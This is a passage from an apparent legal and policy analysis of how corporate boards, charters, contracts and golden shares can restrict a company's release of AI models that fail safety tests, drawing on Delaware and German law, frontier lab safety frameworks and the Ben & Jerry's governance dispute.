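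The duty does not require directors to choose wisely. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because the stockholders were complaining about a business risk that had turned out badly. In 2022 it dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The judge accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but the complaint did not show that the company had broken the law or that the directors had acted in bad faith. Judges are more willing to find bad faith when directors ignore lawbreaking.

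New AI laws could therefore give the duty more force. OpenAI uses its governance framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The framework prohibits deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If directors learned that managers were ignoring that limit and did nothing, a stockholder could point to a likely violation of law as well as a dangerous product. But the company judges what risk is acceptable, so it still has wide discretion to release a model.

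Fernhill's five directors have probably met this duty. They received the test results, heard about the filters and discussed both. A stockholder would need to show that the release was illegal or that the directors acted in bad faith.

### Consent under German law

A German stock corporation has two boards, and nobody may sit on both. The management board runs the business on its own responsibility, and the supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. Section 111(4) of the Stock Corporation Act bars the supervisory board from taking over management, but since 2002 the section has also required either the company's articles or the supervisory board to list types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent.

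The law does not specify what the list must contain. Companies typically include large acquisitions, loans and investments. An AI company's supervisory board could plausibly add the release of a model that had failed a safety test, and it would not need to ask the managers or the stockholders. The consent right lets the supervisory board refuse a release but not order one.

If the supervisory board refuses consent, managers may ask the stockholders to override the refusal, which takes three quarters of the votes cast. Fernhill's investors, with 60%, would need some of the founders' votes to do this. The supervisory board can also remove a consent requirement that it added itself, so a German consent rule may be no more permanent than a Delaware resolution.

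An unauthorized release causes similar problems in Germany and Delaware. Limits on managers' authority generally do not affect outsiders, so a contract that managers sign without the supervisory board's consent usually binds the company, though they may have to compensate it for any loss. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that managers must normally obtain consent beforehand, but can defend against a damages claim by proving that the board would have agreed.

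### Who decides at the leading AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework for their most capable models. None of the three reserves ordinary release decisions to the board.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, leaves deployment decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The two executives approve it and make "the ultimate determination" about deployment plans, then promptly share the report and their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The October 2024 version had them share a decision to deploy before acting on it.

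The policy requires explicit approval from both the board and the trust in one situation, when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, treats this as an additional commitment for special cases. Requiring approval here is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. But the board and the trust approve the Risk Report, which does not come out with each new model. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether the argument played a major enough role to require approval from the board and the trust.

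Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the trust. Anthropic's version history and the July policy together show five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The February rewrite dropped a commitment to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low whatever competitors did. An April revision gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report. A board can strengthen or weaken this kind of policy as quickly as it can pass any other resolution.

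Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision to deploy. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. The 2026 governance framework still refers readers to these arrangements, and the OpenAI Foundation describes the committee as governing safety practices across all of OpenAI.

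A power to reverse a decision is weaker than a right to approve it, because the decision stands if directors deadlock or do nothing. Under the release rule, a two-to-two split among Fernhill's independent directors blocks the model's release. If they could only reverse the chief executive's decision by majority vote, the same split would allow the release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, explains in some detail when a risk can be accepted but is vaguer about who accepts it. One passage leaves certain low-risk deployments to "the appropriate governance function". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher criticizes the framework's governance section for not explaining who makes which decisions, how staff escalate a concern or who can block a deployment. An outsider therefore can't tell from the framework what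 part, if any, Alphabet's board plays.

These are company policies, and section 141(a) still lets the board of a Delaware company overrule its officers. Anthropic's directors could already demand a vote on the next model, but they would need to know enough to see a reason for one.

### What reaches the board

A board can decide only on matters it knows about. Blue Bell's managers had reports of contamination that, according to stockholders, never reached the directors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that its board learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter. A year later, the board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Formal power over releases would not have helped those directors before the launch, because they did not know there was a decision to make.

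Management also controls much of what happens before the board votes. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model. In August 2026 the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Those groups may do it just as well, but a board that had relied on one team for warnings would have to find out who was now responsible for them.

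The law gives boards some help in getting information from management. German managers must report regularly to the supervisory board, and any member of that board can demand a further report to the whole board. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Laster held that Delaware officers share the directors' duty of oversight and must report serious warnings in their area upward. Some companies add their own channels. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on reports that staff may have broken its scaling policy, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director receives it.

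Fernhill's release rule applies only to a model that fails the test. The chief executive's staff choose which version to test, run the test and score it. If they record a pass, the directors never vote. Fernhill could require the testers to send their full results straight to the independent directors, treat an untested model as a failed one, and give those directors money to hire their own evaluators. The directors would still depend on somebody inside the company to tell them a new model was ready.

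## Binding future boards and giving outsiders a veto

Opponents of Fernhill's release rule could argue that it is invalid because directors of a Delaware corporation must stay free to use their own judgment about the business. The rule, they would say, takes away some of that freedom, since it can stop five of the seven directors from doing what they think is right. This objection threatens almost any binding mission, and two decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court seem to support both of its premises.

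### Quickturn and Omnicare

In August 1998, Mentor Graphics offered $12.125 a share for Quickturn Design Systems, which made equipment for checking chip designs, and began a campaign to replace its board. Quickturn already had a poison pill. If a hostile bidder won a majority of the board's seats, only the directors who had been in office when the company adopted the pill could cancel it. After Mentor's bid, the board replaced that restriction with one that barred a newly elected board, for its first six months, from canceling the pill to allow a takeover by a bidder that had supported its election. Seven of the eight directors were outsiders, and their stated reason, that a new board should learn what the company was worth before selling it, was respectable.

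The trial court struck down the delay as an excessive response to the bid. The Delaware Supreme Court reached the same result in *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (1998) for a more basic reason. Section 141(a) gives every newly elected board full power to manage the company. Any limit on that power must be in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none. The delay was short and covered only a possible sale of the company, but the court considered that decision fundamentally important to stockholders.

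In *Omnicare v. NCS* (2003), NCS had agreed to merge with another company and promised to hold a stockholder vote on the merger even if its directors stopped supporting it. It had no right to leave the deal for a better offer. Two officers who held a majority of the votes had promised to vote yes, so the result was certain. Then Omnicare offered more money. Laster (2024) explains in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that a divided Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce these terms because together they "completely prevented the board from discharging its fiduciary responsibilities" to the other stockholders. The court thought the directors should have negotiated a fiduciary out, a clause that frees a board from a promise when its duties require it to act differently. The decision remains unpopular with many lawyers, partly because the buyer had bargained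 for the protection it lost.

### Limits written into the charter

Under these cases, directors must keep their full freedom only where neither the statute nor the charter limits it. Section 141(a) lets a charter limit that freedom, and the *Quickturn* court relied on the charter containing no such limit.

There is a good reason to treat charters differently. Stockholders elect each new board, and an old board that could bind the new one would partly cancel their vote. But stockholders have consented to a charter clause, or at least could have read it before they bought their shares. If Fernhill puts the release rule in its charter, the first premise of the objection no longer holds.

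### How much freedom the release rule takes

The other premise is only partly true. Delaware courts ask whether an arrangement limits directors' freedom on matters of management policy "in a substantial way", a test from *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956). In that case, six stockholders had agreed that the eight directors they chose would vote as a bloc. If seven of the eight could not agree, an arbitrator would tell them all how to vote. The court refused to enforce the agreement because it put directors under pressure to vote against their own judgment.

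Fernhill's directors can all vote as they see fit. The release rule changes only how many votes are needed and whose. In *Quickturn*, even a unanimous new board could not have cancelled the pill in time to help Mentor, whereas Fernhill's board can release any model with three independent votes. Fernhill gets little help from the rule covering only one subject, because the *Quickturn* delay did too, and releasing models is among the most central matters of management policy for a company that sells them.

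The restriction is far more serious if an outsider must consent. A safety nonprofit with a veto, for example, could block the release even if all seven directors wanted to go ahead. Delaware's legislature and courts have argued over vetoes of this kind for the past few years, though the holder was usually a founder who wanted to keep control.

### The Moelis litigation

Ken Moelis founded an investment bank in 2007 and took it public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement that required his advance written approval for 18 kinds of board decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, adopting the annual budget and changing the company's name. He would keep these rights as long as he held roughly 5% of the business and met a few other conditions. He controlled 96.8% of the votes after the offering. By 2024, selling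 stock had reduced his share of the votes to 40.4%, and he owned about 6.5% of the equity, but he still had all 18 approval rights.

A firefighters' pension fund that had held shares since November 2014 sued in March 2023. On February 23, 2024, Laster wrote that with the approval rights in place "the Board is not really a board," and ruled that the rights, taken together, violated section 141(a).

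The company had argued that every contract limits a board. For example, a company that agrees to buy all its power from one supplier cannot buy it elsewhere, yet nobody thinks such a contract is invalid. Laster distinguished commercial contracts from agreements about who governs the company. A bank may forbid a borrower to pay dividends, but it does so to protect its loan. The sole purpose of the Moelis agreement was control. The other parties were the founder and his affiliates, the company received nothing obvious in exchange, and the board had no way to end the arrangement. Laster added that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter. The board could have issued him "a single golden share" carrying the same vetoes.

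Many companies had signed similar agreements, and the legislature moved quickly to protect them. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed on July 17, added section 122(18). The new section lets a company grant such rights by contract despite section 141(a). According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, it took effect on August 1, 2024, but did not apply to lawsuits that had already begun, so the Moelis appeal continued under the old law.

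The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision on January 20, 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court held that the pension fund had sued too late, and it did not decide whether the agreement violated section 141(a).

The Delaware Supreme Court based its decision on the difference between void and voidable acts. A void act never has legal effect and can be challenged at any time. A voidable act is effective until a court sets it aside, and a court may refuse to do so if the challenger waited too long. The justices held that an act is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result. Moelis's company could have put each of the approval rights in its charter, so they were at worst voidable, and a challenge nine years later came too late. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses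 Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) predicts that stockholders will find it harder to bring such challenges in practice.

The decision also helps people who want to put a veto in a charter. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, decided in June 2026, Laster (2026) worked out what it meant for similar rights held by the founders of an insurance business. Some judges and lawyers had suspected that certain board powers, such as approving a merger, were so basic that even a charter could not restrict them. Laster reads the Supreme Court as rejecting that idea. On his reading, a charter can require a stockholder's approval for decisions large or small, and can narrow the directors' fiduciary duties to match.

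That would easily cover a veto over releasing dangerous models. But Laster infers much of it from arguments the justices declined to adopt in a case they decided on timing grounds. A later court could still find a limit, most likely in a case where a veto had done serious damage.

### What a contract can do now

Under section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, a company can promise to do something, not to do it, or to get somebody's approval first. The other party must be a current or prospective stockholder, or someone who holds stock through an intermediary. A safety nonprofit with no connection to Fernhill could presumably qualify by buying one share. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in return.

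The contract can require approval from "1 or more current or future directors". Fernhill could therefore promise a stockholder that it will not release a failed model unless a majority of its independent directors approve. This avoids the doubt about whether a bylaw can give some directors a veto that others lack.

A contract of this kind cannot contradict the company's charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter, as the Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) also explains. The contract binds the company but doesn't change how the board's votes count. If Fernhill's five directors voted for the release, their authorization would be valid, but the company would be breaking its promise.

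Only the charter can give certain directors extra votes, attach a veto to a class of shares, or confine the company to a narrower purpose. A company that wants to give a governance veto to someone who owns no stock should also use the charter, because section 122(18) does not cover that person and a court could apply the old *Abercrombie* test.

Ordinary commercial contracts can restrict releases without relying on the new section. A cloud provider could refuse to host models that fail a safety test, and an insurer could make coverage depend on passing. Either would be protecting itself in a real commercial deal. If a cloud contract also let the provider veto Fernhill's budget and choose its chief executive, a court might well treat the contract as a governance agreement.

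A contract can be harder to change than a charter because every party must agree to an amendment unless the contract provides otherwise. Delaware law always leaves some way to amend a charter, although Laster points out that a company can come close to preventing amendments by requiring a particular stockholder's consent.

Drafters also have to decide whether to include a fiduciary out. Goosehead, the insurance company in Laster's 2026 case, added one to settle the lawsuit. Its board may now act without the founders' approval if it reasonably determines that its fiduciary duties require it, normally after hearing from the founders. Such a clause makes a veto easier to defend in court, but it would also give a board determined to release a dangerous model an argument for ignoring the veto. With section 122(18) in force, Fernhill probably doesn't need to offer a fiduciary out.

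### A valid power can still be misused

Adolf Berle, a corporate law scholar, wrote that corporate action must be "twice tested". A court first asks whether the company had the power to act and followed the required steps. It then asks whether the people who used the power followed their fiduciary duties in doing so. Quickturn's delay failed both tests, with one court finding that it failed the first and another that it failed the second. Craigslist's poison pill failed only the test of duty, since directors generally have the power to adopt a pill.

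Section 122(18) addresses whether a corporation has the power to sign such a contract, but it doesn't excuse directors from their duties when they sign. Suppose Fernhill's board grants a release veto to a respected safety nonprofit a year before anyone tries to take over the company, after taking legal advice and discussing the veto's possible drawbacks. A court would probably let that decision stand. If the same directors grant the veto to the chief executive's brother a week before they expect to lose an election, the contract may be just as valid formally, but a stockholder would have a strong claim that they were protecting their jobs.

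The same applies to each use of the release rule. An independent director who votes no because the filters seem weak is using the rule as intended, but one who votes no until the company agrees to hire the director's relative is disloyal, even though the charter gives that director the vote.

### What the holder of a veto owes

Directors owe fiduciary duties whenever they vote, but a stockholder generally owes none and may vote selfishly unless it controls the company. For conflicted transactions, section 144 of the Delaware Code now defines control narrowly. A controlling stockholder has a majority of the votes for directors, can choose a majority of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to be as powerful as a majority owner. A nonprofit whose only right was to veto releases would meet none of these conditions. Anthropic's trust, whose Class T share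 elects most of the directors, appears to meet the definition. Even a controlling stockholder does not owe damages for mere carelessness.

Courts had sometimes found that a veto alone gave an investor control. In *Basho* (2018), Laster held an investor liable after it used its contractual vetoes to block a software company's other sources of money and then forced the company to accept the investor's terms. The newer definition would make a similar claim harder to win against a small stockholder.

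When a charter transfers board powers to someone else, that person performs the board's "powers and duties" under section 141(a). The pension fund in the Moelis case therefore argued that whoever holds a charter veto over a basic board decision must accept a director's duties. The Supreme Court did not adopt this argument, and Laster takes its silence as a rejection. The argument is weaker for a single veto than for 18. Someone who must approve the budget, the officers and every large investment is more or less running the company, which isn't true of someone who can only refuse one kind of release.

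This freedom is useful to a safety nonprofit, which could refuse a release without weighing the profits stockholders would lose. It would be equally useful to a competitor that bought the veto, so the document that creates the veto should restrict who can hold it and what they may use it for.

### The US government's share in US Steel

A special share is stock that carries a veto. The charter creates a class of shares, often containing only one, and lists the decisions that need the holder's consent. Many charters already let the board create new classes of preferred stock on its own, and the terms it sets count as part of the charter. A board with that authority could therefore issue a veto share without another stockholder vote. The holder can use the share to block a decision, but Laster doubts that the share can oblige a board to take one.

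The best-known recent example is the US government's golden share in US Steel, which President Trump made a condition of allowing Nippon Steel of Japan to buy the company in June 2025. US Steel needs the consent of the president or the president's representative to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, cut its promised investment or transfer production abroad. It also needs consent to close or idle certain plants before agreed dates, except for ordinary temporary stoppages. After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments will exercise these powers.

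The government used its position within months. In September 2025, US Steel told workers at Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company the government would use the share to prevent this, and US Steel reversed its decision.

Whether a plant keeps rolling steel is an operational decision, much closer to the release of a model than to a merger. The share shows that a Delaware corporation can reserve such decisions to an outsider, and that the outsider can get its way without going to court. But the government had unusual advantages, because it could have blocked the whole acquisition and because Nippon Steel owned all the ordinary stock, which left no other stockholders to object to the veto. A nonprofit with a similar share in Fernhill would have to find out about a planned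 release, understand the test results and perhaps pay for a lawsuit. The US Steel share also serves whatever policy the current administration favors, so a mission is safer with a holder whose own purpose is hard to change.

### Promising future profits

Companies can also use contracts to commit money rather than decisions. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The share would rise with profits, measured against world economic output. A company with ordinary profits would owe little or nothing.

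Suppose world output is $100 trillion a year. Fernhill promises 1% of any annual profit between 0.1% and 1% of that amount, and 20% of any profit above 1%. If it somehow earned $2 trillion in a year, it would owe:

$$0.01 \times \$0.9\text{ trillion} + 0.20 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$209\text{ billion}$$

A board that put the chance of this at one in 10,000 would be giving up about $21 million in expected value, or less if it discounted the payment for being far in the future.

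The proposal's legal argument relies on that low initial cost. Courts already let directors make gifts they expect to benefit the company, and a promise to share a windfall could help the company recruit staff, win public trust and avoid hostile regulation. Directors can weigh those benefits against a payment that will probably never come due.

This is a good argument for letting directors sign. *Quickturn* threatens the clause less than it would threaten a release veto, because a promise to pay leaves future directors free to run the business as they choose. Companies routinely take on long-term debts. Enforcing the promise could be harder. Courts often refuse to enforce a bare promise of a gift, so the contract should give the company something in return. A later board facing a $209 billion bill would also have a strong incentive to move profits into a company that had never signed. And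 the clause would not have delayed Fernhill's release, because it determines who benefits from a successful model and leaves the company free to launch a dangerous one.

### Three drafts of the release rule

Suppose a new investor buys the 60% of Fernhill's votes that outsiders hold, replaces all seven directors, and wants the failed model on sale immediately. Fernhill's old board could have prepared for this in several ways. The shortest is a board policy:

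> Management may not release a model that has failed the safety test unless a majority of all the independent directors approve that release.

The new board can repeal this at its first meeting. A sentence forbidding later boards to repeal it would not help, because under *Quickturn* an old board cannot limit a new one in that way.

The old board could instead have made a contract with a nonprofit that owns one share:

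> Fernhill will not release a model that has failed the safety test unless a majority of all its independent directors approve. Fernhill will not amend its charter to permit such a release without the nonprofit's written consent. Any change to this agreement requires the nonprofit's signature. The nonprofit may ask a court to stop a release that would break this agreement.

The new board cannot repeal the contract, but it could break the contract and offer to pay damages. That is why the draft mentions a court order, though a judge would still have to agree that one was appropriate. The draft's sentence about the charter matters because Section 122(18) makes a contract unenforceable where it contradicts the charter, and the investor has enough votes to approve an ordinary charter amendment. The sentence might not defeat such an amendment, but it would at least give the nonprofit a reason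 to go to court before the vote.

A charter clause can be just as brief:

> The corporation may not release a model that has failed the safety test without the votes of a majority of all the independent directors. This clause limits the powers of the board under section 141(a).

This clause would survive a hostile board but not a hostile majority owner, unless the charter makes the clause harder to amend. The contract has some chance of surviving both.

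The investor has an easier way around all three drafts. It can fill the four independent seats with people who don't work for Fernhill or invest in it and who happen to think the model is safe enough. They approve the release, and Fernhill has obeyed its policy, its contract and its charter. To stop this investor, the rule has to require consent from someone the investor cannot replace:

> The corporation may not release a model that has failed the safety test without the written consent of the holder of the Class S share. Any change to this clause or to the rights of that share, including a change by merger, also requires the holder's consent.

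If the nonprofit holds the Class S share, the new board cannot lawfully release the model until the nonprofit agrees. The old board would also have needed the nonprofit's agreement, even if all seven directors had found a good reason to release the model.

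## Ben and Jerry's: a reserved mission power in use

The closest precedent for the veto in Fernhill's Class S share is at Ben & Jerry's. From 2000 to 2025, most of the company's directors chose their own successors, and Unilever, which owned all the stock, had promised not to remove them. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and could block certain decisions that affected the brand. In 2021 the board used its authority on a question that mattered a great deal to Unilever, and within a year Unilever had found a way around the board.

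### What the 2000 agreement divided

Unilever paid $43.60 a share for Ben & Jerry's. Co-founder Ben Cohen attached the merger agreement to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022) in a later lawsuit. The agreement created a board of 11: the chief executive, seven independent directors, two directors chosen by an outside company called Meadowbrook Lane, and one chosen by Unilever. The first independent directors came mainly from the old board. Each year the independent directors nominated candidates for their own seats, and Unilever had to elect those candidates. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

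The agreement divided the other decisions by subject, and it also limited who could enforce each part.

| Subject | Who had the last word | Who could sue Unilever over it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and removing independent directors | The independent directors | Any director in office before the breach, or a rejected nominee |
| New products, product standards, marketing and trademark licensing | The chief executive, unless a board majority reasonably found a step inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity | Ben & Jerry's itself |
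| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility", with no specific veto | Ben & Jerry's itself |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of directors | Ben & Jerry's itself |
| Business plan, finance and operations | Unilever, after consultation on the plan | Ben & Jerry's itself |

Ben & Jerry's was now a subsidiary, run by a chief executive whom Unilever appointed, so enforcing the mission and brand clauses depended on the company suing its own parent. Two men also had a right to sue Unilever at its expense, but only over a few other promises, on matters such as staff benefits, a living wage and the company's presence in Vermont. Food Online (2000) described this right more broadly, reporting that two directors could sue if Unilever violated the agreement.

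The directors' powers were also set out in a contract rather than in the company's articles of incorporation. The articles attached to the agreement included a long mission statement but no veto, and they allowed the company to pursue any lawful business. The parties promised to amend the articles and bylaws as needed to carry out the deal.

The arrangement seems to have worked for two decades. Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed jointly with the independent directors, credits the board with preventing the closure of a Vermont factory, resisting cheaper ingredients and adopting standards against genetically modified ingredients. The brief also quotes Unilever's former chief counsel on the board's permanence: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

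### The sale to the Israeli licensee

In July 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. A company owned by Avi Zinger sold the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under license, and the directors intended to let that license lapse. They had a plausible basis in the brand clause, which let them block the chief executive from licensing the trademark. Without a renewal, Zinger would have had to stop using the name.

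In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger. Legal Insurrection (2022), a conservative legal website, reported that he received rights to the brand name in Hebrew and Arabic but not in English. The rights were permanent, so the directors would have no renewal to refuse.

The brand clause let the board prevent "any action by the CEO", but the seller was Unilever, not the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever had also held an international license to the brand since 2000. The directors argued that the sale needed their consent. Unilever told Fortune (2022) that it had the right to make the deal and "the deal has already closed."

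The board voted five to two to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. Just Food reported that on August 22, 2022, Judge Andrew Carter refused to block the sale while the case continued, because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage, but judges usually decide that for themselves.

The two sides settled in December 2022, so no court decided whether the brand clause covered a sale by Unilever. Zinger kept the trademark rights. Sales continued in Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. According to the directors, Unilever promised in return to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to organizations chosen by the board's chair, and pay $20 million over time to a company that buys from Palestinian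 farmers.

### Statements, donations and the chief executive

In November 2024 the directors sued again. They said Unilever had blocked statements about Gaza, including a call for a ceasefire. Fortune (2024) reported that they also accused Unilever of blocking donations to Jewish Voice for Peace and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. They later added a complaint about a post criticizing Donald Trump that Ben & Jerry's had planned for Inauguration Day 2025. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's.

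The brand clause let directors stop the chief executive from approving marketing material, but it did not let them publish anything. For that they had to rely on their "primary responsibility" for the social mission and on the 2022 settlement, which they say confirmed their authority over public statements. Similarly, the holder of a veto over AI releases could stop a launch but could not make the company publish the results of a failed test.

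The directors also depended on a chief executive who answered to Unilever. According to their brief, a Unilever executive told Dave Stever, then chief executive, to fix his board, and said, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don’t change." The brief says that in March 2025 Unilever announced Stever's removal before the directors' advisory committee existed, and gave the board four days to respond. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. The agreement required Unilever to consult in good faith but left the decision to Unilever, so he might have lost the job even if it had consulted properly.

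The foundation's funding was also less secure than it looked. The company had to make annual charitable contributions for at least ten years, but after that only if the foundation's activities remained "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". According to the brief, the foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years, until Unilever demanded an audit during the lawsuit and withheld most of a year's payment.

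Jerry Greenfield, the other founder, left in September 2025. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated was gone.

### The separation and the new bylaws

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent, and kept a 19.9% stake, according to ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). The merger agreement gave the directors no veto over who owned Ben & Jerry's.

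Within days, Magnum introduced bylaws that limited directors to nine years, counting years already served. The limit ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The directors say Magnum also required them to sign a code of conduct that would give it control over their personal phones. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by late January six of the eight board members had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

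The agreement barred Unilever and its successors from removing independent directors unless their colleagues requested it in writing, and none had. The directors argue that a bylaw cannot cancel a promise in a contract, whether Magnum calls the result removal or disqualification. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports the other side's position that this was a lawful application of governance rules. Magnum has also accused Mittal of abusive conduct and fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

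On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the directors and the foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He acknowledged that the clauses giving the board its authority were "in tension with" those limiting the directors' power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). But he read the agreement as listing all of the board's powers, and suing for the company was not among them.

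The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed under the settlement (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The challenge to the eligibility rules fits the one right the agreement gave individual directors, which was to contest removals and appointments. Judge Castel has not decided whether Magnum broke the agreement.

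Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors with backgrounds in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also signaled that it would replace the foundation. In Cohen's view, the company added the directors improperly, but the company replied that it was following the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A board with reserved mission powers therefore still formally exists, but its former members say the owner chose the current ones.

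### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published in May 2026, that directors like these can be too bold as well as too timid. People usually worry about timidity, because the directors have no financial stake in the mission, and founders, investors and employees with stock all press them to put profit first. But these self-appointed mission guardians, as Fried and Reiter call them, also lose nothing when the company does, and investors cannot dismiss them. They may therefore take steps that are ruinous for investors and also bad for the mission.

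Fried and Reiter use Ben & Jerry's as their main example. The 2021 announcement that it would end sales in the West Bank set off boycotts, lawsuits and sales of Unilever stock by state pension funds. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The directors had wanted to end the West Bank sales, but they ended up with a licensee who could sell there forever. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and soon had to take him back. They prefer Anthropic's structure, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust that elects most of the board.

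The theory is based on three companies, and by Fried and Reiter's count only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI fully protected their guardians from investors. Two bad outcomes show that the danger is real, but they are very little evidence of how common it is.

The damage to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, with the stock down 8% in the first week. But Unilever also warned that week that rising costs would squeeze its profit margin. Its shares fell again in January 2022, after news that it had tried to buy GSK's consumer health business for £50 billion. The state pension funds sold almost $1 billion of holdings, a real cost but a small part of the total.

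The two sides also disagree about how the dispute began. Fried and Reiter write that the directors announced their decision over Unilever's objections, while the directors say Unilever supported it at first. The directors also blame Unilever for defeating the mission by making the sale. If the agreement had clearly prohibited that sale, the directors might have achieved their aim at the same cost to investors. So the episode can be used to argue for stronger guardians about as well as for weaker ones.

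Losses to investors are a poor test of a safety veto, because any useful veto will sometimes cost them money by holding back a profitable model. Letting investors dismiss the guardians reduces the risk that the guardians will do too much, but increases the risk that they will do too little.

Fried and Reiter's point about self-defeat is harder to dismiss. After the announcement, Zinger went from holding a license that would expire to holding permanent rights. Before using a veto, its holder should work out how the owner could respond.

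### A release rule that follows the model

Fernhill's Class S clause has the same gap as the brand clause at Ben & Jerry's, because it covers only releases by Fernhill itself. Suppose the new investor sets up a second company, Fernhill Cloud, and Fernhill's board sells it the model's weights at a fair price, and Fernhill Cloud starts selling the model the next morning. Fernhill can say that it has released nothing, and Fernhill Cloud has no Class S share. A judge might treat the sale of the weights as a release by Fernhill, but by then customers would already be using the model.

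A better clause covers the asset as well as the decision:

> The corporation may not release a model that has failed the safety test, or sell, license or otherwise transfer its weights or the right to run it, without the written consent of the holder of the Class S share. The corporation may not allow any company it controls to do so. The holder may sue in its own name to enforce this clause.

This wording applies whether the chief executive, the board or a subsidiary arranges the transfer. Its last sentence is there because of Castel's ruling. The clause would need an exception for cloud providers and outside testers, who need copies of the weights to do their work. Their contracts should forbid any other use.

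Stopping a transfer before it happens matters more for a model than for a trademark. Unilever could, in principle, have bought the Hebrew and Arabic rights back from Zinger, but nobody can reliably recover copied weights. The nonprofit therefore needs notice of a proposed transfer early enough to go to court first.

Magnum's term limits exposed a further weakness in rules that rely on independent directors. If Fernhill's bylaws define who counts as independent, whoever controls the bylaws can disqualify the directors who vote no. That definition belongs in the charter, with the same protection against amendment as the rule itself.

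Even the better clause binds only Fernhill and the companies it controls. An investor who owned Fernhill outright could hire its engineers into a separate company and train a similar model there. Selling the weights to Fernhill Cloud would take an afternoon, while this route would take months and a great deal of computing power.

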